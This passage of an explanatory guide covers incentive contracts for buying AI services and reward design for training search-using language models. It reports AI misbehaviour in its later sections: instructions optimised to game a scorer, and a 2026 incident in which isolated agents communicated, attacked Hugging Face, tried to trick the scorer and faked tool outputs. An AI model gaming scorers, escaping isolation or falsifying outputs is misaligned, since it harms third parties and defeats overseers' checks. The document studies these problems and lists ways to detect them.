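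*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that model substitution was widespread among the unofficial sellers of model access it audited. Its first recommendation is to buy directly from the official provider. This avoids dishonest resellers but doesn't prove which model the provider runs. Saig and colleagues cite Cai and co-authors (2025), who concluded that substitution is hard to detect from responses alone and suggested using hardware to verify the model.

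### When the buyer can leave early

Paying for results can also fail because of when the buyer stops. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, consider a buyer who pays for each success and leaves after the first, perhaps because she needs only one answer. The provider then collects one payment whichever model it runs, so it prefers the model that costs less per success. In their data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus costs 3.36 times as much per attempt. A success from Sonnet therefore costs about 36% as much as one from Opus.

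Paying only for an unbroken run of successes doesn't help if the buyer leaves after the first failure. The provider then never collects anything, so it runs the cheaper model.

Velasevic and colleagues prove that the contract with the smallest maximum payment bases pay on how well the whole record fits each model. Here a success is 1.22 times as likely from Opus as from Sonnet, and a failure is 1.28 times as likely from Sonnet as from Opus, so any single result is weak evidence of which model produced it. Velasevic and colleagues also find that the buyer must set aside more money when the models are hard to tell apart.

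### When to pay for a closer look

Measuring quality costs money too. Sreenivas and Larson show that a fixed cost of checking doesn't change the buyer's best share, but it may make the purchase not worthwhile. In a simple example from Saig and colleagues, a good model costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, but she has to spend 1 to find out whether it ran. She pays 1 to the provider and 1 for the check, so she gains nothing.

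Their adaptive contract lets her start with a cheap check and decide from its result whether to buy a better one. The contract fixes three things in advance:

1. which results of the cheap check lead to a closer look;
2. what she pays if she doesn't look closer;
3. what she pays for each result if she does.

The buyer can find the cheapest payments for any given inspection plan by solving a linear program like the investor's, then repeat this for every plan and keep the best contract. This soon becomes impractical, since ten possible results from the cheap check already give 1,024 plans. Saig and colleagues prove that no efficient method can come close to the best contract in every case, but they give fast methods for some useful cases, including one where the two checks are independent and the buyer wants the costliest model.

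They tested the idea on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts, with three older OpenAI models. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. The closer inspection cost $0.30 per answer and was a human judgment of whether the answer beat one from GPT-4 Turbo. The buyer gained $2 if it did. Under the best contract, the buyer inspects only short answers and pays $0.47 for each one that wins. The buyer pays $0.03 for every long answer without the human judgment.

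This is enough to make the provider run GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three. The provider earns about half a cent more per answer with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o mini, and pays about 0.44 cents more to run it. Only 11% of GPT-4o's answers are short, so inspections cost the buyer 3.3 cents per answer instead of 30. She keeps $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without adaptive checking.

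The saving depends on the prompts, the size of the reward and the cost of checks. When Saig and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times, the adaptive contract was strictly better about 90% of the time, and in those cases the gain was mostly between 1.5% and 21%. They also had to assume the $2 reward. If rewards are very large, the buyer may as well check everything, and if checks are very expensive, she shouldn't buy any checks.

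In a second experiment, with software bugs, the buyer first runs two tests on the provider's fixes and can then pay for eight more. When tests are cheap, she should run the extra ones only if the first two both pass. When they cost more, she should run them only if both fail, and when they are very expensive, she should never run them.

The buyer could save more by inspecting at random. But as with the investor's trials of rejected projects, she can always lower her cost further by inspecting less often and making the payments larger, so there is no best contract. Saig and colleagues suggest a rule that an inspection may not raise the provider's pay. In one of their examples, random inspection under this rule cuts the buyer's total cost from 6.6 to 6.375.

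### When the provider subcontracts

A provider may buy part of the work from another provider, which may in turn buy from a third. Each provider that buys work then has the same problem as the original buyer. Suppose the provider in the worked example only passes the question on to a second company, which runs the models. The provider can't see the second company's choices, so it keeps part of its own share and offers the company the rest.

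The buyer now does best by offering 0.25 of the value, and the first provider passes on 0.10. The second company runs the cheaper model to a quality of 36, and the buyer keeps 27 instead of 41.2. To get the better model, she would have to offer about 88% of the value and keep less than 9. Companies that work on a report together and split one payment have a similar problem. As *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) explains, Holmström showed in 1982 that each member of such a team gains only part of what its effort produces, so each does too little.

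*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes rules for longer chains of delegation. If A hires B and B hires C, then B checks C's work and sends A a signed record of the check. A verifies B's own work and that B checked C's work properly. If C's mistake harms A, B is liable to A, and C is liable to B.

The user can't be expected to audit every company in a long chain. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which a company must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. They also suggest holding the payment in escrow, along with a deposit that the provider loses if the buyer successfully disputes the work.

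The proposal is a design and includes no experiments. A signature shows who vouched for the work, but B could sign without checking it, just as the invoice monitor could approve invoices without reading them. A therefore needs a way to test how well B checks, perhaps by reviewing a few pieces of C's work directly. Liability also covers losses only up to the amount that the company accepting it can pay.

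### Reports that the buyer can check only in part

Sreenivas and Larson measure quality on questions with known answers, and Saig and colleagues assume that a more expensive check will reveal more about quality. An open-ended report may have no known answer, and spending more on checking it may not reveal more about its quality. The buyer can check whether a source exists, whether it supports a claim, and whether a calculation is right, but it is much harder to check whether the provider missed an important source or gave the evidence the right weight.

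If a buyer pays only for what she can check, the provider has no reason to spend tokens on the parts she can't. It could produce a report in which every citation is accurate but the conclusion is wrong. Paying a bonus for unverified claims of success is no better. In the model in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), any such bonus leads the agent to claim success every time.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task until each piece has a precise check. This works well for the factual parts of a report, but they class open-ended research as hard to verify and in need of either a trusted provider or expensive oversight. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) combines payment for outcomes with liability for defects. Liability gives the provider a reason to avoid only the mistakes that will later come to light.

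Checking a random sample of the factual claims takes less work than checking them all. If a report makes 30 checkable claims and three are false, checking six at random finds at least one false claim about half the time, and checking twelve does so about 80% of the time. As with the investor's trials, she should choose the sample after the report is in. Sampling won't find errors in the part she can't check.

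For the parts of a report she can't check, the buyer could order a second report on a few of her questions and compare the conclusions. But two providers may run the same model and make the same mistakes. She may do better to pay for a verified model and a set number of tokens, since the provider then has no reason to put more effort into the parts she can check.

### A buyer's checklist

1. **Specify the work.** The contract should name the model and version, the token limit, and any work the provider may subcontract. It should require a source for each factual claim and a probability for each prediction, and say what counts as a serious error and who decides.
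2. **Sample after delivery.** The buyer should draw claims at random and add any that her decision depends on. Some of her ordinary requests should be test questions whose answers she already knows.
3. **Verify the model as well as the report.** *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends at least three separate runs of a private test. It treats a standard deviation in accuracy above 5% as a warning sign, as well as response times whose standard deviation exceeds 15% of their average. The buyer should keep the raw responses, model name, date, price, response times and token counts, in case of a dispute.
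4. **Pay on what the checks can support.** If she can measure quality, she can offer a share somewhat above the point where the provider should switch models. If she can measure only part of it, she can pay for capped tokens from a verified model and hold back a bonus until she has checked the sample. The contract should also say what she owes if she leaves early.

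## Training and testing language models that gather information

Developers train a language model with a reward instead of paying it for its report. The reward is a number that a scoring program gives to each attempt at a task. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same question, and the training program adjusts it so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely. This can work even if the model doesn't value the reward or have access to the scoring rule. When people later use the model, it usually receives no reward, but it keeps the habits it formed in training.

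### What carries over from contracts

The earlier calculations of which behaviour earns the most under a rule still hold. If guessing scores better than searching, training tends to produce a model that guesses. The learning algorithms that Sreenivas and Larson tested came close to the predicted behaviour, but they had only a few dozen options. A language model can write anything, and training can reinforce only what the model has already tried, so it may not learn the behaviour that scores best.

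Other results depend on assumptions that don't hold when a developer trains a model. A model can't refuse the job, so the developer doesn't have to make it worth accepting. Limited liability doesn't apply either, because negative scores work as well as positive ones. The training program compares each attempt's score with the average of the others, so adding a fixed amount to every score changes nothing. The quadratic rule left the investor with almost no profit, but a developer gives scores instead of money, so the rule is no more expensive to use than a match bonus.

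An older forum post, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, treats the size of agency rents as a crucial consideration because rents would make AI systems rich. That assumes a system can keep what it earns and spend it later, which a model cannot do with a training score. Whether the model believes a promise matters only when the terms appear in its instructions, and experiments are needed to determine whether such terms have any effect.

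Hidden effort is also a different problem with language models. The investor couldn't see whether the analyst had worked. A developer can count a model's searches, but she can't easily tell whether they were useful.

### Rewarding an answer and a confidence together

A common reward for training models to reason is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This is a match bonus, and it pays a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also have the model state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, and they subtract the squared error of that confidence:

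reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second term is the quadratic rule again. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only if the model states its true probability, q = p. That leaves p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

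The quadratic term alone would not achieve this. A model could get a perfect score of 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0, while an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right would average −0.21. Adding the reward for correctness raises the honest answer's average to 0.49, while the deliberate error still gets 0.

A logarithmic penalty doesn't work either, because it has no upper limit. If correctness earns a reward of 1, an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right scores below 0 on average, so the deliberate error scores higher. A larger reward for correctness shrinks this range of probabilities but never removes it. Damani and colleagues show that a suitable reward exists for any proper rule whose scores are bounded.

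The combined reward also strengthens the incentive to investigate. It equals a match bonus of 1 plus a quadratic rule with a scale of 1, apart from a constant. If a model faced the analyst's choice, its average reward would be 0.25 for a guess, 0.49 after the quick check and 0.81 after the thorough one. Most of the extra incentive is for the thorough check, as it was when the investor used the quadratic rule.

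Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two passages. They removed one or both of those passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. A separate training run used mathematics problems. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of answers it gets right, with answers grouped by confidence.

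| Test | Before training | Correctness only | Correctness and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA, calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other question sets, accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other question sets, calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics, calibration error | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

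The new reward made the model's stated confidence far more accurate, with almost no loss of correct answers. Telling the model trained on correctness to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that stated 62% for every HotpotQA answer would have had almost no error. The results are weaker on this second measure, with a randomly chosen correct answer having higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. On unfamiliar questions the calibration error was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. The experiment also supplied the passages, so it tested honest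 reporting rather than effort in searching.

### Rewards for useful searches

A reward for the final answer gives the same credit to every search in an attempt, including the pointless ones. Several groups therefore score each search separately. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes two such methods. StepSearch has a stronger model write sub-questions, then scores each search against the documents those sub-questions turn up. IGPO scores each search by how much it raises the model's own probability of producing the correct answer.

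Suppose the first search raises that probability from 10% to 40%, the second raises it to 80%, and the third repeats the second. Measured by the natural logarithm of the probability, the gains are 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Their sum equals the gain from a single search that raises the probability from 10% to 80%, so a model can't earn more by splitting one search into several or by running the same search twice.

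*IG-Search* (2026) uses a slightly different baseline. It compares the model's confidence in the correct answer given the documents it found with its confidence given random documents. In its tests, a baseline with no documents gave the worst results, mainly on questions that require several linked facts.

Both IGPO and *IG-Search* require the developer to know the correct answer during training. They can teach a model to search well on questions with known answers, but that skill may not carry over to open questions.

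*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) presents a system called InfoReasoner, which favours searches that most reduce its uncertainty about the answer. The table gives the share of answers that exactly match the correct one for InfoReasoner and for Search-R1, an earlier system that learned from rewards for the final answer.

| Question set | System | One search | Two searches | Level it reaches |
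|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | InfoReasoner | 11.0% | 41.4% | 42.6% |
| HotpotQA | Search-R1 | 9.8% | 32.4% | 34.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | InfoReasoner | 1.6% | 30.2% | 39.5% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Search-R1 | 1.6% | 19.4% | 30.1% |

Most of the benefit came from the second search, which is not surprising for questions built from linked facts. Accuracy stopped rising by the fourth search in three of the four rows. InfoReasoner made better use of the same number of searches, but measuring the gain from each search took 226 of the 472 seconds in an average training step.

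It is less clear how much of such an advantage comes from the reward. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* warns that an apparent gain may come from favourable test conditions instead of better credit for each search, unless the experiment holds everything else fixed.

### Charging for searches

The analyst bore the cost of his own work, but searching lowers a model's reward in training only if the developer includes a penalty for it. Suppose the quick check takes two searches and the thorough check takes seven. Under the combined reward, the model does best to make the thorough check if the penalty per search is below 0.064, the quick check if it is between 0.064 and 0.12, and neither if it is higher. Because the developer sets the penalty and can count the searches, she can get whichever check she wants without leaving anyone a rent.

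When a reward favours search for its own sake, leaving out the charge for searching can keep a model from finishing its task. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a model was trained to answer chemistry questions that needed an average of 3.15 calls to outside tools. One version of the reward credited the right calls and ignored extra ones. The model learned to make 18.33 calls per question, half of them repeats. It made 98% of the right calls, but in 97% of attempts it ran out of calls before it gave an answer. When the reward also scored the share of calls that were right, the number of calls came within 0.1 of the number needed.

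*LexiHorizon* (2026) rewards search more cautiously, raising the reward for an answer by 0.5% for each tool call, up to 15%. An attempt whose answer earns no reward therefore gets no bonus. But a model that can already answer correctly still gains from making up to thirty needless calls, or fewer if it reaches the limit on the total reward first.

A flat charge on every call can cause the opposite problem. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) works out when this happens for a model that answers questions about video. The model can answer at once or first use a tool, for example to zoom in. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses η and a tool call costs at least C, answering at once scores best whenever

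(accuracy with the best tool − accuracy without) < C / (1 + η)

With a charge of 0.1 and a loss of 1 for wrong answers, a tool has to raise accuracy by more than 5 percentage points to be worth using. If no tool does, training makes tool use steadily rarer. As it does, the average reward approaches the reward for answering immediately, so each remaining attempt with a tool falls further below the average.

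The gain in accuracy from searching varies between questions. If a search raises accuracy by 50 points on one question in twenty and does nothing for the rest, a model that can't yet tell the questions apart gains only 2.5 points on average. It therefore learns to stop searching and never learns which questions benefit from it.

*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) tested a rule from an earlier system, which multiplies the reward by 0.9 if the model has searched at all. Under that rule, a model that is right 85% of the time without searching gains from searching only if its accuracy rises above about 94.4%. Searches after the first don't reduce the reward further. Training with this rule produced a "tool-shy" model that searched too little on questions that required outside knowledge. Under another reward, the model searched nearly every time. The system's own reward, which also scores the steps of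 the search, did better. Compared with the untrained model, it reduced the search rate from 80.5% to 74.7% on an easier set of questions and raised it from 71.4% to 94.0% on a harder one.

The usual remedy is to charge only for searches the model didn't need:

- *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allows some slack. If a task takes four calls, the model can make six before it pays anything.
- *LightSearcher* (2025) records the fewest calls that have ever led to a correct answer on each question and penalises calls beyond that number.
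- *SAAS* (2026) estimates whether the current model can answer without searching. If it can, every search costs something. If it can't, only searches beyond the shortest successful attempt do.

With the last two methods, a lucky guess can be mistaken for knowledge. On the investor's yes-or-no question, a model that never searches is right half the time. Over five attempts, it has a 97% chance of being right at least once, and the question is then wrongly recorded as needing no research. A developer can guard against this by requiring several correct answers in a row, or by asking questions whose answers are hard to guess.

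### Promises in a prompt

A user who hires a trained model can't change its training reward, but she can promise it a bonus. *Teaming Up with AI* argues that it is plausible to treat such systems as profit-seeking agents, partly because they can understand and react to economic incentives. Tests of promised rewards give this view only limited support.

*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on tasks that economists use to measure human effort. Offers of money had no consistent effect on accuracy, and the same model did better on one task and worse on another when offered money. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* similarly found that motivating language had no detectable effect on success in 240 runs with two models and 60 tasks. Giving the models more computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

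Models can evidently do better work when told to, so *Artificial Effort* can't fully explain its result by saying that a model always runs the same computation and has no effort to adjust. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers told models that a writing competition was important and that they had to perform well. This improved the output in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, and judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time.

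*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that attempts to motivate models had mixed effects on their effort and performance. Threatening a loss of money had more effect than offering a gain for every model except Llama 3. Discouraging language had a more consistent effect than encouragement, and it made the work worse.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) helps explain the pattern. In four of its six tasks, the researchers only stated an incentive, and behaviour didn't change. In the other two, a bargaining task and a committee vote, the incentive was part of the rules that determined the result, and behaviour did change. A promised bonus doesn't change what makes an essay good, but the payoffs in a game determine which move is best, so a model that follows instructions has to take them into account.

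*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* describes an experiment by Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025) in which language models played both principal and agent. The principals chose among enforceable incentive contracts, contracts based on trust, and bonus contracts, and the agents then chose how much costly effort to make. The principals favoured enforceable incentives over trust, and models that deliberated longer came closer to what game theory predicts. Effort was just a number the agent picked, so the experiment shows how models reason about contracts, but not whether a contract makes them work harder.

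### Paying to inform a teammate

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* tests the choice to gather information more directly. Two models each have a case with several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the teammate can find out which one, by making a query. The game then runs as follows:

1. Each model either answers an easy question of its own, which earns 0.35, or pays 0.10 to query the other's case.
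2. A model that has made a query can post a warning.
3. Each model picks an option for its own case. The best safe option earns it 0.15, and if both models pick correctly, each earns another 0.50.

If queries are the only way to find the unsafe options, two models earn 0.55 each when both query and 0.35 each when neither does. But a model that queries alone gets −0.10, so querying raises a model's own expected payoff only if its teammate is more than 90% likely to query too.

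The researchers measured each stage separately because a team can fail at any of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always queried, and its teams always succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 queried 90% of the time and succeeded 78% of the time. The figures were 51% and 22% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and 27% and 0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Some smaller models gathered information but failed to make use of it. OLMo-7B, for example, queried 77% of the time, but the information got through in only 11% of cases.

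In a second test, the researchers scripted the teammate so that a query always led to success. They told the model what share α of the team's reward of 1 it would receive. With a query cost of k, the query pays privately only if

α − k > 0.35

When a query costs 0.10, the model gains from making it only if its share is above 45%. The team gains at any share, so a smaller share creates the same conflict between private and common interest that economists study in teams.

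Three models started querying very close to the predicted share. Sol never queried when its share was 5 percentage points below the boundary and always queried when it was 5 points above. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra did almost the same. Opus queried 15% of the time just below the boundary and every time just above it. Fable 5 and Muse queried more than half the time at every share, and Fable 5 queried in 98% of the decisions where a query cost it more than it gained.

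All five models answered at least 99.7% of questions about the payoffs correctly, so these departures weren't mistakes in arithmetic. Some of their written explanations acknowledged the private loss and gave priority to protecting the teammate. The set-up mattered too, since Fable 5 rarely queried in the full game. A principal therefore has to test the particular model in the particular task, because a model may not choose its best response to the stated terms even if it can work it out.

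### Getting the score without the information

The same experiment shows that a score can rise while the behaviour it was supposed to encourage nearly disappears. The researchers used a program called GEPA to rewrite the models' instructions to raise their scores. Muse's team success rose from 22% to 100%, but its queries fell from 51% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so Muse's new instructions were to avoid that option and pick the next best.

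The researchers then kept the instructions fixed and changed the game. The success rate fell to 12.5% when visible value no longer affected which option was unsafe, and to 0% when the least valuable option was the unsafe one. Muse with its original instructions succeeded 89% and 100% of the time in these two versions, so the cases weren't too hard.

The proposed remedy, CREDIT, uses sets of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, and scores instructions by the worst result in each set. With instructions chosen this way, Muse always queried and succeeded in all three versions, but it also queried when it had no need to. In the last version, the query improved the result in only 7% of cases.

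Muse's shortcut was a pattern in the questions. A model can also learn about the program that marks its answers, as an analyst can study the critic whose review determines his pay. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it rewards the model for reporting the probability that the scorer will accept an answer rather than the probability that it is right. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right and, if it is wrong, a 30% chance of being accepted because it looks well sourced. Under the reward from Damani and colleagues, the model then does best by stating 72% confidence.

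### The Hugging Face incident

A severe example came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

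Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours they had a way to produce the expected answers. But they assumed that the scorer would also check how they got those answers, and they spent much of their later work trying to get around this check, which, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the same inquiry, reports that the most common reason agents gave in their written reasoning was to learn about the scorer so they could trick or tamper with it. Other reasons included getting solutions to particular tasks or access to shared systems. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read them.

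The evidence on motive is fairly good, but it doesn't show where the behaviour came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists several questions for a fuller inquiry, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

Cheating on a smaller scale may be common. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-made summary of an earlier METR report, states that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take eight hours or more involved cheating. It attributes this to training that rewards outcomes rather than honest effort, which is plausible but harder to establish than the count.

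The incentive to fool the scorer is particularly strong on impossible tasks, because honest work on them always scores 0. If an attempt to fool the scorer earns 1 one time in five and 0 otherwise, a developer has to give more than 0.2 for a correct report that the task can't be done, so that honesty scores better on average. She should give this credit only on tasks that she knows are impossible, or the model will learn to give up on difficult ones.

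### Signs that a model is studying the scorer

A developer can look for differences between what helps a model answer the question and what only helps it pass:

- **The evidence changes but the answer doesn't.** She can keep the wording of a question the same and change the facts that a search would find. A model that does real research should change its answer.
- **The score depends on one scorer.** If results improve on the scorer used in training but not on an independent one, the model is probably learning the first scorer's habits.
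- **The model passes impossible tasks.** Honest work can't do this, so even a single pass deserves investigation.
- **The model reproduces the scorer's mistakes.** Suppose she plants twenty yes-or-no questions whose recorded answers are wrong. A model that researches them and is right 90% of the time will match about two of the recorded answers. One that has learned to predict the record will match many more.
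- **The work is about the marking.** Reading test files or looking for the scoring program rarely helps to answer a question about the world. A long search for sources may be wasteful, but it is still research.

She should keep the logs where the model can't alter them. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that agents had deliberately produced false tool outputs in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although all the examples it saw were small. She should also keep some of these checks out of training. If every check affects the reward, the model can learn to pass them too, and they will no longer be informative.
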